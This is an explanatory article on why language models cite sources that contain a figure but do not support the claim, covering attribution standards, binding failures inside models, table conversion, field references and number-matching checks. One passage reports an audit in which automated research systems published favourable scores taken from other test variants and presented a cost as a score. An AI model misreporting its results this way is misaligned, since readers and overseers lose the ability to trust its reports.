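# Right number, wrong meaning: checking whether a cited source supports a claim or only contains its figure

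## What a figure in a sentence claims, and what it means for a source to support it

In source-grounded generation, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) writes from documents that a user supplies or the system looks up. People use it to summarise company filings, answer questions from web pages and draft research reports. The text usually includes citations that link a sentence to the document or passage behind it, so that readers can check the source.

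*Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system. Its search component gathers passages from documents, databases and the web and stores them in a citation database. A second component splits each candidate finding into smaller statements and runs a new search for evidence on each. Findings that pass go to a writing component, which drafts the report section by section. A last pass finds the stored passages closest to each sentence in the draft and repairs the citations. This pass was added because drafts still had missing or invented citations, even though the writing component had instructions to cite.

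A claim is one checkable statement from a text of this kind, and a single sentence can hold several. Take an invented sentence from a company's annual report:

> Active users rose 15% to 2.3 million in 2025, while revenue rose 8% to $540 million.

Suppose a page reports 15% growth in users, and a model cites it for the sentence "Revenue rose 15% in 2025." The page contains the figure, but the claim is wrong because the 15% refers to users. Jia and colleagues use almost the same example to explain why a report can be untrustworthy even when every number in it appears in its sources.

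### The parts of a numerical claim

A figure such as 15% becomes a claim only when a sentence ties it to an entity (the company, person or country concerned), a measure (the thing counted or measured), a period, a unit and a scope (the group or boundary covered, such as one subsidiary or the whole company). These five make up the figure's binding, or what it refers to. The kind of statistic also matters, because the mean and median salaries for the same staff in the same year can differ by thousands of dollars.

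| Part | The 15% in the source | The 15% in the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 15 | 15 |
| Unit | per cent | per cent |
| Entity | the company | the company |
| Measure | active users | revenue |
| Period | 2025 | 2025 |
| Scope | the whole company, by implication | the whole company, by implication |
| Kind of statistic | growth on the year before | growth on the year before |

Six of the seven rows agree, which is why the error is so easy to read past.

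The five-part binding comes from *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026), a set of test questions about company filings. One question asked how many shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number appears in a holdings report, but it is the position of one firm in the group, so the answer got both the entity and the scope wrong. The group's total was 2,854,645.

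Researchers who extract measurements from scientific papers divide them up in much the same way. In MeasEval, a 2021 competition that Avram, Zaharia and colleagues (2021) entered with *UPB at SemEval-2021 Task 8*, programs had to find each quantity, its unit, any modifier such as "approximately", the measured entity, the measured property, and qualifiers that change how to read the figure. For biomarkers, the bodily signs that doctors measure to detect or follow disease, *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* (2026) says that the biological fluid, the assay, the population, the disease state, thresholds and timing can drastically alter a measurement. So the seven rows above suit a company report but would be too few for a blood test. The labelling rules in *Multi-Source (Pre-)Training for Cross-Domain Measurement, Unit and Context Extraction* (2023) leave out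 page numbers, citation numbers and formulas, which have no binding to get wrong because they don't give an amount.

Much of a binding is never printed next to the figure. The source sentence above names no company, gives the year only in its first half, and leaves the reader to assume that it covers the whole business. In the holdings reports that Zhu and colleagues used, even the unit depends on the filing date, with values in thousands of dollars before 3 January 2023 and in dollars afterwards. In a simpler case, Avram and colleagues' program gave the unit of "300 m × 400 m" as metres instead of square metres. Their best components scored 93 out of 100 at finding quantities and 96 at finding units, but only 72 at linking quantities to entities, properties and qualifiers. The models are from 2021 and learned from fewer than 300 texts, so the scores are long out of date, but the order of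 difficulty is still useful.

### Two ways for a figure to be wrong

A claim can fail on its value, on its meaning, or on both.

| | Meaning right | Meaning wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Value right** | "Revenue rose 8% in 2025." | "Revenue rose 15% in 2025." |
| **Value wrong** | "Revenue rose 9% in 2025." | "Profit rose 12% in 2025." |

The 9% is a copying error in an otherwise faithful sentence. The source contains neither the 12% nor any mention of profit. Both figures are absent numbers, meaning they don't appear in the source and can't be calculated from it. The 15% is a misattributed number, meaning it appears in the source but describes something other than what the claim says. Everything that follows is about misattributed numbers, which are in the top right cell.

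The sorting is open to some argument. Someone who starts from the question "How much did revenue grow?" will say that the value is wrong, since the answer is 8% and the model wrote 15%. Zhu and colleagues accept that a comparison with the correct answer would reject such a claim, but point out that it gives no reason for the failure. They instead trace the figure to the place in the source that the model took it from, check whether the digits match, and only then check whether the figure there refers to what the claim describes. Under this procedure, the claim about 256 shares passes on value but fails on binding. It also fails on a third verdict, support, because the cited row does not back a group holding.

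Knowing where a wrong number came from helps an editor fix it. An editor who knows that the 15% came from the phrase about users can change "revenue" to "active users" or change 15 to 8, and either sentence will be correct. An invented number has no source passage to correct it against. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in papers that AI agents wrote about their own experiments. It distinguishes results with no source in the agent's files from misattributed results, which were taken from the wrong experiment, metric or run. In its hand-labelled sample, about four in five unsupported figures were misattributed.

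### Present, true and supported

"The number is right" can mean that the figure appears in the source, that the claim is true, or that the source supports the claim. A source supports a claim if someone who read only that source could conclude that the claim holds. The grading instructions in *LOOMSUM* (2026), a study of summaries that combine text and tables, distinguish the first meaning from the third. Under these instructions, a number does not earn a mark merely because it appears somewhere in the evidence. It must also refer to the correct metric, entity, unit and reporting period.

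The difference between a true statement and a supported one is clearest when the source contains a mistake. In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced names and other entities in 1,000 Wikipedia passages with false ones, then had eight OpenAI and Meta models summarise the passages, rephrase them or answer questions from them. In their opening illustration, a student has written that Confucius was a US philosopher of the Civil War period, and a model asked to summarise the student's work calls him a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period. The model's statement is true, but the student's work doesn't support it, and a teacher who read only the summary would not learn of the mistake.

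One method of planting errors picked each replacement by adding random noise to a word's numerical representation. With these errors, GPT-4o's summaries silently restored the original in 5.35% of cases, but they left the item out in 83%. Of the items that appeared in some form, about a third appeared only in their true version. That share was nearer a tenth with a second method, in which a language model chose a plausible substitute. The first method may have produced some odd words that GPT-4o was more likely to correct. Larger models restored the original more often than smaller ones from the same family. Telling GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to use only the given text roughly halved the rate. All of these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may not carry over to current ones.

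In one example from Li and colleagues, the source text describes Kilimanjaro as the highest mountain in the world, at 8,848 metres. The model writes that Everest, not Kilimanjaro, is the highest, at approximately 8,848 metres. The statement about Everest is true and its figure appears in the source, but the source does not support it because it gives 8,848 metres as the height of Kilimanjaro. The number is therefore misattributed, even though it is accurate. If the model had copied the original sentence, the source would have fully supported the claim, but the claim would have been false.

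This literature uses "factuality" in nearly opposite senses. Li and colleagues use it to mean agreement with the world, whatever the source contains, while Jia and colleagues count a claim as a factuality failure when its cited passage does not support it.

### A reader's test for support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definition of support, which it calls "attributable to identified sources". A statement *s* is attributable to *P*, the passages that a system offers for it, if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm "According to *P*, *s*." In the example, a reader would affirm "According to the annual report, revenue rose 8% in 2025", but not the same sentence with 15% in place of 8%.

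The full definition also requires the test to be applied to a paraphrase that stands on its own. A reader can't check "He was 25 years old" against a source without knowing who he was and when, so the claim to check is "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released." Numerical claims often need the same treatment. "It grew 8%" needs a company, a measure and a year before anyone can check it.

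Rashkin and colleagues turned the definition into a task for nine trained annotators, with five judging each item. Annotators first read the model's output without the source and decided whether it made sense. They then saw the source and judged whether it fully supported all of the information in the output. They didn't see the source at first because people who can see it tend to use it to fill gaps in the output. An output that changed even slight details counted as not fully attributable. For summaries, annotators judged the whole text at once, because a source can support two fragments separately but not what they convey together. In the false revenue claim, for example, the source supports "revenue rose" and a 15% rise in 2025, but not the combination.

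The standard allows for arithmetic. In one of the paper's examples, a passage gives the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the total to be checked is 558, which appears nowhere in the passage. The paper lists this among the harder cases because the reader must know which films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times refer to the cinema versions. Arithmetic can also support a claim based on the annual report. If revenue rose 8% to $540 million, it was about $500 million the year before (540 ÷ 1.08), so the sentence supports that claim even though it doesn't contain "500". But rounding limits how exact the claim can be. If the company rounded both figures to whole numbers, the earlier revenue could have been anything from about $497 million to $503 million.

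People apply the test fairly consistently. On four sets of outputs, pairs of annotators agreed about attribution 88% to 92% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.69 and 0.79. Agreement with two experts on a smaller sample was lower, at 0.54 and 0.61, and the experts were stricter. In the question-answering data, most of these disagreements arose because the answer gave a person's full name and the document gave only a surname, so it was unclear whether they meant the same person. People can therefore disagree about whether a source supports a claim because of details that a numerical claim depends on, such as whom or what the figure describes.

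The test leaves truth aside on purpose. Rashkin and colleagues take the source as given and leave its quality to other methods.

### Entailment, and how to score a check

Automatic methods usually replace the hearer with a relation between two texts. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The source sentence entails "Revenue rose 8%" and also the weaker "Revenue rose". It contradicts "Revenue rose 15%", since revenue can't have risen by both amounts in the same year. It neither entails nor contradicts "Profit rose 12%", so that claim is neutral. If the second half of the source sentence were missing, the claim that revenue rose 15% would also be neutral, because the source would mention only users. Contradicted and neutral claims are both unsupported.

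Whether a source supports a claim is one thing, and whether some check accepts the claim is another. *Same-Number Citation Swaps* (2026), a study of automatic judges of financial evidence, defines acceptance as a decision under a stated rule, separate both from source support and from numerical correctness. Three measures describe how well such decisions line up with support:

- Precision is the share of accepted claims that are in fact supported.
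- Recall is the share of supported claims that the check accepts.
- Specificity is the share of unsupported claims that the check rejects.

Suppose a report contains 100 claims, 75 supported and 25 unsupported. One check accepts all 100. Another accepts 60 of the supported claims and 5 of the unsupported ones.

| | Accepts everything | Accepts 65 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 75 of 100 = 75% | 60 of 65 = 92% |
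| Recall | 75 of 75 = 100% | 60 of 75 = 80% |
| Specificity | 0 of 25 = 0% | 20 of 25 = 80% |

The first check doesn't test the claims, yet it reaches 75% precision because three quarters of them were supported to begin with. On a report with 95 supported claims in 100, it would reach 95%. The second check's precision also depends on the share of claims that are supported. On a report where only half are, the same recall and specificity would mean accepting 40 supported claims and 10 unsupported ones, and precision would drop from 92% to 80%.

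## How a correct figure comes to describe the wrong thing

Between the original document and the finished sentence, software turns the document into text for the model, the model reads that text, and the model writes, often from its own notes. At any of these steps a figure can lose the words that give it its meaning or pick up the wrong ones. Take an invented table for two companies:

| Subscription revenue, $ million | 2024 | 2025 |
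|---|---|---|
| Alder | 310 | 340 |
| Birch | 195 | 220 |

Each sentence below copies a figure from this table correctly, and the table supports none of them.

| Sentence | Wrong part | What the figure refers to | A likely route to the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Birch earned $340 million from subscriptions in 2025." | Entity | Alder | The table becomes a line of text in which 340 stands next to "Birch" |
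| "Alder earned $310 million from subscriptions in 2025." | Period | 2024 | The model reads the neighbouring column |
| "Birch earned $220 thousand from subscriptions in 2025." | Unit | Millions of dollars | The heading with the unit never reaches the model |
| "Alder's revenue was $340 million in 2025." | Scope | Subscriptions only | A summary shortens "subscription revenue" to "revenue" |

### Labels lost before the model reads

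A language model usually receives a table as text. Written out row by row, the table above becomes "Subscription revenue, $ million 2024 2025 Alder 310 340 Birch 195 220". Only the order of the items connects 340 with Alder and 2025. A model can often recover the columns by counting, but if Alder had no figure for 2024 and the conversion skipped the empty cell, the row would read "Alder 340" and counting would put the 340 under 2024.

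Splitting a document into passages can separate a figure from the heading that explains it. Systems that look up sources often cut long documents into pieces and give the model only the pieces that best match the question. If a cut falls just below a table's heading row, the model might get "Alder 310 340 Birch 195 220", with no measure, unit or year. The same can happen in prose, where a heading such as "European operations" may apply to three pages that never mention Europe again.

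Company filings often state the unit once and then leave it out, so their figures depend heavily on labels of this kind. *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization* (Cao, Raman and colleagues, 2024) examines model-written summaries of US annual reports. In one summary, the model used a remark printed above a table to convert a value to the right unit. Another filing lists a credit facility as "$750,000", evidently in thousands, and the summary correctly gives it as $750 million. Without a remark about thousands, a model would probably have copied $750,000, and a reader who saw only the same passage would have had no reason to object.

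It is harder to say how many errors start this way. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, gave one model the same tables in three text formats. The model misread or left out table content in 14.0% of its responses with JSON (a format for labelled data), 14.3% with Markdown and 17.5% with plain comma-separated values. So the layout makes some difference even when the model has the whole table. The comparison doesn't include tables that have lost their headings, which would probably cause more errors.

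### Linking a figure to its label

When the labels do reach the model, it still has to connect 15% with users and 8% with revenue. Early research tested only whether models registered quantities properly. In *Probing of Quantitative Values in Abstractive Summarization Models*, White (2022) trained small networks, called probes, to recover a quantity or its unit from the activations of each of eight summarisation models. Activations are the numbers a model computes for each word of its input.

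No model's activations consistently beat the baselines, which included random numbers. For percentages up to 99.9, the typical error was 11.7 with activations from T5, 9.4 with random numbers and 4.6 with activations from ProphetNet. Probes usually identified the unit almost perfectly, but for three models their accuracy fell to between 43% and 73% when the quantities ran up to 999.9. White was trying to explain why summaries contain made-up numbers that are not in the original text, and left open whether poor activations were the cause. Even a model that registers a number perfectly can connect it with the wrong word.

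Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied how language models connect entities with their attributes. Their main test used short texts. For example, a text might say that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To answer that Bob lives in Bangkok, the model has to keep track of which person goes with which country. Most of the experiments used LLaMA-30B, a Meta model with about 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

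They proposed that the model gives both members of a pair the same internal mark, much as a cloakroom puts the same number on a coat and its owner's ticket. They called this mark a binding ID. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose mark matches his. For a country *a* in pair *k*, they proposed that the activation is a simple sum:

> activation(*a*, *k*) = *f*(*a*) + *b*(*k*)

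Here *f*(*a*) represents the country and *b*(*k*) the mark. The people's names have the same structure, with marks of their own.

If this is right, changing the mark without changing the country should be possible. Feng and Steinhardt averaged activations over many texts to estimate the difference between the two pairs' marks, then added that difference to the activation for France and subtracted it from the one for Thailand. The text stayed the same, but the model now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Its accuracy fell from at least 99% to 3% or less. Swapping the marks on the names had the same effect. When they swapped both sets, the marks matched again and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random changes had almost no effect.

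On this account, if the marks on 15% and 8% in the annual report's sentence were swapped, a model would write that revenue rose 15%, even though it had registered both figures correctly. Feng and Steinhardt's experiment shows that the link between a number and what it describes is separate from the number. Because they forced the swap, the experiment doesn't show how often a model gets the link wrong by itself.

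### What makes the link fail

Models link entities to their attributes partly by order. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that activations record the order in which entities and attributes appear, and that changing this record changes which attribute the model pairs with which entity. The record becomes less precise in a long list. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models on lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam". To find what Ann loves, a model can use the position of her group in the list, her name, or an internal pointer to the answer. The researchers separated these routes by copying activations from one text into another so that each route led to a different answer.

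Position worked well at both ends of a 20-group list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many of the others came from groups near the one position indicated. In the Alder row, such a slip would report the 2024 figure as the 2025 one. But the experiment set the three routes against each other, so its percentages don't measure how often a model makes mistakes when nobody interferes with it.

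The number of pairs a model can keep apart depends on its size and training. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measured how many pairs it takes for recall to fall halfway from its single-pair level to chance. Across 11 models of up to 3 billion parameters, this number grew roughly as model size to the power 0.82, so doubling the size multiplied it by about 1.8. A coarser test on larger models gave less regular results. The older Pythia models managed only 3 to 6 pairs at every size from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, while a newer Qwen model with 3 billion parameters reached the test's limit of 24. A company's three-year income statement can easily contain more than 24 figures.

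Gur-Arieh and colleagues also increased the distance between the groups by adding filler sentences. With 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of filler, the position signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the signal from the name weakened too. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) found signs that models reread a link from the source text when a question requires it, instead of keeping it in a fixed place. If they do, a model could read the wrong label each time it writes a new sentence about a figure.

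A sentence can also use one word to complete two statements. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) tested models on pairs of sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The models had to pick the right object for a given person and verb. Qwen3-32B barely beat chance and several much larger open models often failed, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded. When each sentence contained only one person, verb and object, most models were nearly perfect. Financial prose has similar constructions, such as "Alder's revenue rose and Birch's fell 8%", but Bogdan and Lindsey didn't test figures.

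### The right value can be there and go unused

When a model gives the wrong value, its activations may still encode the right one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave small models texts that set KEY1 to "apple" and KEY2 to "banana", with filler after each, and then asked for KEY1. Depending on the model and the distance, 65% to 100% of the errors were wrong values from the permitted set. When the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 made such errors across 256 tokens of filler, a probe could still recover the right value from its activations 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

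This suggests that repeating the link close to the question is a simple remedy. With 1,024 tokens of filler, the same model got none of 400 questions right. When Karim and colleagues restated the correct pair every 128 tokens, it got 399 right. They knew in advance which pair the question would ask about. A system writing a report does not know this, but it could still repeat the heading and unit beside each value it passes to the model.

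In *Legible Failures* (2026), Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari found the same gap in a wider range of models, with up to 14 billion parameters. Each text had eight pairs. When a model answered wrongly, a probe picked the right value about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for a random guess among the eight. In a similar task, they shifted the activations towards the probe's choice, without supplying the correct answer. Accuracy rose by an average of 17 percentage points across eight models, but the shift also made 3% to 36% of the previously right answers wrong, depending on the model.

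It is uncertain how much of this carries over to long documents. The experiments used artificial texts and short answers, mostly with models far smaller than current leading ones. The 14-billion-parameter model in *Legible Failures* already answered 98% of the questions correctly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that the weakening signals might explain why models often miss information in the middle of long inputs. Karim and colleagues leave question answering over documents as an open problem. None of these studies traced a misattributed number in a real report to a failed link. Failed links are a plausible cause, but this work doesn't show what share of the errors they explain.

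### Misreading a complete table

Yang and colleagues' study comes closer to ordinary use. They tested nine open models, which they describe as having 1.7 to 20 billion parameters, on answering questions about tables, checking claims against them and writing descriptions of them. They looked for data referencing errors in the full responses, including the reasoning before the final answer. An error could be a wrong citation, such as mistaking a value in the "Organization" column for one in the "Award" column, or an omission, such as leaving a row out of a list that should have been complete.

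Claude Sonnet 3.7 did the marking, with the correct answer to each question in front of it. A manual check put its accuracy at about 93%. These are some of the results for questions about Wikipedia tables:

| Model | Responses with a referencing error | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.2% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0% | 77.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.7% | 78.4% |
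| Llama 4 Scout | 46.5% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.6% | 43.3% |
| Table-R1-Zero-7B | 19.3% | 76.1% |

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors, with most of the improvement coming between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Across families, size did not reliably predict errors, as Llama 4 Scout shows. More correct answers also did not always come with fewer referencing errors. Table-R1-Zero-7B, which is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with extra training on table questions, had a share of correct answers 33 percentage points higher than the original model, but its referencing errors were slightly more common.

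Qwen3-8B made referencing errors in 33.6% of its responses to questions about financial reports, more than twice its rate on Wikipedia tables. All these rates include omissions, so misattributed values account for only part of them. They also count errors in responses that reached the right answer, as 47% of Qwen3-8B's flawed responses to the Wikipedia questions did. Such errors matter more when the reasoning is published as a report than when someone wants only the answer.

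Telling Qwen3-8B not to miscite or omit anything only reduced its error rate on the Wikipedia tables from 14.0% to 12.5%. A critic, a second model that looks for errors in the first one's responses, helped more. Yang and colleagues generated eight responses to each question and kept those in which the critic found the fewest referencing errors. On questions where only some of the eight had such errors, this raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on the Wikipedia tables from 64.6% to 70.4%. Taking the most common of the eight answers worked about as well (70.8%), and taking the most common answer among the responses they kept worked best (73.5%).

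In another test, the model rewrote each stretch of a response until the critic accepted it or eight attempts had failed. This raised accuracy over the full question sets by 0.4 to 12 percentage points. The models themselves hadn't changed, so many of the errors must have been avoidable slips. But the critic, again Claude Sonnet 3.7, had the correct answers, which nobody has when writing a new report. A small critic trained to work without those answers was less effective, reducing Qwen3-8B's error rate from 14.0% to 10.1% on the Wikipedia tables and from 33.6% to 31.2% on the financial ones.

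The study did not examine causes closely, but in preliminary tests, making a model pay more attention to the table just before it cited a value reduced later errors. This would fit the finding that small models often have the right value available but fail to use it.

### What gets lost in writing

A summary has to leave words out, and some of those words limit what a figure covers. "Active users rose 15%" easily becomes "users rose 15%", which also counts people who signed up and never came back. Shortening "40% of renewing customers chose an annual plan" to "40% of customers chose an annual plan" changes the denominator and probably makes the claim false.

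Cao and colleagues counted errors of this general sort in 2024. They had models summarise 1,000 annual reports, and the lead author then checked every number in the summaries of 20 reports for each of three models. The author sorted the errors into four types:

- A fabricated number has no basis in the report.
- An arithmetic error comes from a wrong calculation, such as adding loans of $300 million and $250 million to get $600 million.
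- A rounding error comes from rounding a figure wrongly.
- A context mismatch uses a number from the report for something else, such as calling $75 million in profit $75 million in debt.

Between 4% and 6.5% of the numbers were wrong, and context mismatch was the most common type for all three models:

| | Claude 2.0 | Claude 2.1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All numerical errors | 6.48% | 3.97% | 5.74% |
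| Context mismatches | 2.43% | 1.59% | 3.28% |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they were never precise. A typical summary contains 6 to 12 numbers, so 20 reports give only about 115 to 230 numbers per model, and each context mismatch rate is based on a handful of cases. For Claude 2.0 and GPT-4, the four types also add up to less than the published total. Even the paper's main example of a context mismatch is doubtful. The summary gives marketplace subscriptions as 89% of 2018 revenue, and the report gives the same share of total revenue for both 2018 and 2017, which seems to support the claim.

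The category also doesn't distinguish between causes. The model may have connected a number with the wrong label while reading, dropped a qualifier while writing, or never used the text that explained the number. More than 60% of the material that GPT-4 copied almost word for word came from the first fifth of a report, so a definition near the end could easily have had no effect.

Cao and colleagues told GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 to work step by step, check their calculations and give each number a clear context from the source. In a sample of 10 reports, GPT-4 then made far fewer numerical errors, but Claude 2.1 did not.

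### Retyping from notes

Many systems write from notes they took earlier. A model reads the annual report and notes "2025 growth: 15%". Later, while drafting a paragraph about revenue, it writes "Revenue rose 15% in 2025". The note isn't exactly false, but it omits what grew, so it is natural to read it as revenue growth. Yang and colleagues saw something similar within single responses, where a model that had misread a value once often repeated the mistake, relying on its own text more than on the table.

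*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 75 papers by five automated research systems, which found correct figures that described the wrong thing. One system, Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2, ran experiments in four stages and gave the writing model summaries of all four. One of its papers reported a score of 25.39, but the program submitted with the paper had scored 22.79. The higher score was genuine, but it belonged to a variant that the system had tested along the way. Four of the system's seven failed score checks came from choosing a favourable score in this way. A paper by another system, DeepScientist, presented a cost as a score for which higher was better, so the worst result, 1,035.1, looked like the best.

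Adding citations after the text is written can make such an error harder to notice. The repair step in the Nomad system, for example, searches for the stored passages closest to each finished sentence. For "Revenue rose 15% in 2025", the closest passage could well be the annual report's own sentence, since it contains the words "revenue" and "rose", the figure and the year. The false claim would then link to a genuine source. Errors seem likely to survive this way, but Meng and colleagues' audit cannot show how common this is, because its reference check covered only whether the cited works existed.

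### Inserting figures by reference

One way to avoid retyping is to have the model write the name of a labelled field wherever a figure should go. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, called this symbolically grounded generation. The model receives data in which every value has a label, and might write:

`Alder earned {alder.subscriptions.2025} from subscriptions in 2025.`

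A program then replaces the field name with "$340 million". The model can't mistype the value, and the number stays linked to its field, so a reader can point to it and see where it came from. The field name also keeps the company, measure and year together, unlike a bare 340 in a set of notes.

The researchers tested whether models chose the right fields when they described 20 basketball games from tables of statistics. GPT-3.5 chose a field that fit the surrounding words 99.8% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 99.5% of the time. For comparison, a simple program searched the finished text for each value in the data and linked any match to that value's field. Only 35% of its links were right in GPT-3.5's texts and 46% in GPT-4's. Small numbers recur throughout basketball statistics, so a 7 in the text could come from any of dozens of fields. In a separate test with human readers, links to the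 source fields cut the average time to check a text by about 20%.

By the study's automatic measures, the biographies produced with this method were mostly as good as ordinary model output, but the basketball reports usually scored lower. Up to 4% of the texts in a test contained a reference that the program couldn't fill in. When GPT-4 instead wrote normal prose first and added the field names afterwards, the quality generally stayed closer to that of ordinary output, but the model had to generate roughly twice as much text. That order also brings back some of the risk of adding citations later, because the model picks the figure first and then a field to match it.

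Field references depend on accurate and complete labels. If a heading was lost when the table was prepared, the field will lack it too, and before a prose report can be turned into labelled fields, a person or program has to read it correctly. The model also still chooses the words around the field. It could write "Alder's profit was" and then insert the field for subscription revenue. The error would be easier to spot because the field name contradicts the word "profit", but the method doesn't prevent it.

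### A tag on every claim

ScientistOne, the research system that Meng and colleagues built, applies a similar rule to claims that don't come from a table. It first drafts an outline in which every factual claim must carry a tag pointing to a particular piece of evidence, such as a line in the experiment log, an entry in a score file or a cited work. A program checks that the evidence exists and that the main score matches the best recorded run. A language model then looks for contradictions, exaggerated claims and unfair comparisons, and another step corrects or removes whatever failed. The system writes the paper, section by section, only after these steps.

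Because rewriting can introduce new errors, the system checks the finished draft against the tags once more. It corrects or deletes claims that fail, then removes the tags. In the audit, all 12 of ScientistOne's papers with a reproducible score reported it correctly, compared with 5 of 12 for AI Scientist-v2. The five systems differed in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tags.

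Meng and colleagues also measured how often the numbers in ScientistOne's papers matched the log lines in their tags. Of 639 numbers, 627 matched. Most of the 12 failures were mistakes by the checking program, which had, for instance, treated the "80GB" in a chip's name as an experimental result. Meng and colleagues counted at most four real mismatches.

The program accepts a claim if the number in the sentence and the number in the log line differ by no more than 5%. It doesn't compare what the two numbers describe. If the annual report's sentence were a line in the log, "Revenue rose 15% in 2025" could carry a tag pointing to that line and pass, because the line contains a 15.

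## Searching the cited text for the number

Number matching accepts a claim if its figure occurs in the source, whatever the figure describes there. ScientistOne's check on its tagged log lines is a form of number matching. A number-matching program needs no language model and gives the same answer every time. It can catch invented figures, but how many it catches depends on how it compares numbers and how much text it searches.

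### The procedure

A typical program works in five steps:

1. It extracts the figures from the claim and the source. In their evaluation of Nomad, Jia and colleagues count any run of digits as a figure, including commas, decimals, a minus sign or currency symbol in front, and a suffix such as "K", "million" or "%". They tag years separately.
2. It normalises the figures, which means writing them all in one form. "$1.5M" becomes 1500000.
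3. It allows for rounding by treating two figures as equal if they differ by no more than a set tolerance, such as 5%.
4. It searches a chosen stretch of text, which could be one sentence, one page or every document the report cites.
5. It accepts the claim if every figure in it has a match, and otherwise rejects it.

The program extracts 15%, 2300000, 2025, 8% and $540000000 from the annual report's sentence. It accepts the false claim because both of the claim's numbers, 15% and 2025, are on that list. It would also accept "Revenue fell 15% in 2025", because it never compares the words. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that this kind of check accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers in their data.

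The first two steps can themselves introduce errors. Meng and colleagues report that their program read the subscript in the formula *S*<sub>*k*−1</sub> as the number −1 and looked for it in the experiment log. A program that drops units will match 15% with "15 offices". One that converts percentages to decimals has to do so in both texts, or it will treat 15% and 0.15 as different numbers.

The tolerance is a compromise. At 5%, $540 million matches anything from $513 million to $567 million, so "about $550 million" passes. "Revenue rose 8.3%" also passes when the source gives only 8%, although nothing in the source justifies the extra digit. A percentage tolerance doesn't work for calendar years, because 2025 would match every year from 1924 to 2126.

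### Matches by chance

A misattributed number passes whenever the search covers the place it came from. An invented number can pass too, if the same figure happens to occur somewhere in the text. Suppose that any one number in the source matches with probability *q*. It then fails to match with probability 1 − *q*, and *N* independent numbers all fail with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>. This gives

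> P(at least one match) = 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>

There are 90 whole-number percentages from 10 to 99. If the source's figures are spread evenly over them, *q* is 1/90, and an invented percentage has an 89% chance of matching at least one of 200 figures. Four-digit numbers have 9,000 possible values, so the chance falls to 2%.

| Figures searched | Percentage from 10 to 99, exact match | Four-digit number, exact match | The number 5,000, within 5% |
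|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.06% | 25% |
| 20 | 20% | 0.2% | 68% |
| 200 | 89% | 2% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 11% | over 99.9% |

The last column shows how the tolerance weakens the check. Any number from 4,750 to 5,250 now counts as a match for 5,000, so the extra digits lose most of their value in preventing chance matches.

The table shows how quickly chance matches grow, not how common they are, because real figures are not spread evenly. Small and round numbers probably match by chance most often. A model that invents a growth rate is more likely to write 10% than 87%, and 10% is also more likely to be in the source.

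Several matching numbers are much stronger evidence than one. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) calculates how much stronger for a related problem, deciding whether two published charts show the same data. If 20 points agree, each to about one part in a thousand on both axes, the probability of coincidence is at most about 10<sup>−120</sup>. The calculation excludes simple sequences, since two unrelated charts can easily both run from 1 to 10. A sentence in a report rarely has more than two or three numbers, so it gains little from this. Even a long run of matches shows only that the numbers came from the source, not that the report describes them correctly, since a copied table with two column headings swapped would still match perfectly.

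### One page or a whole filing

*Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (2026), a web report by Kampakis and Co, trading as Tesseract Academy, used real company filings to measure the effect of search scope. The data came from FinanceBench, a public set of 150 questions about filings, with answers from 16 model set-ups. People had already marked all 2,400 answers as correct, incorrect or refusals. For each of the 1,617 answers that gave a figure, a program searched for that figure first on the page that the benchmark lists as evidence and then in the whole filing.

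If correct answers count as supported claims, the published rates work out as follows:

| | Evidence page | Whole filing |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct numbers searched (median) | 69 | 1,270 |
| Specificity (wrong answers rejected) | 57.4% | 3.6% |
| Recall (correct answers accepted) | about 69% | about 96% |
| Precision (accepted answers that were correct) | 78.0% | 68.6% |

Accepting every answer unchecked would have given a precision of 68.8%, so searching the whole filing was slightly worse than not checking at all.

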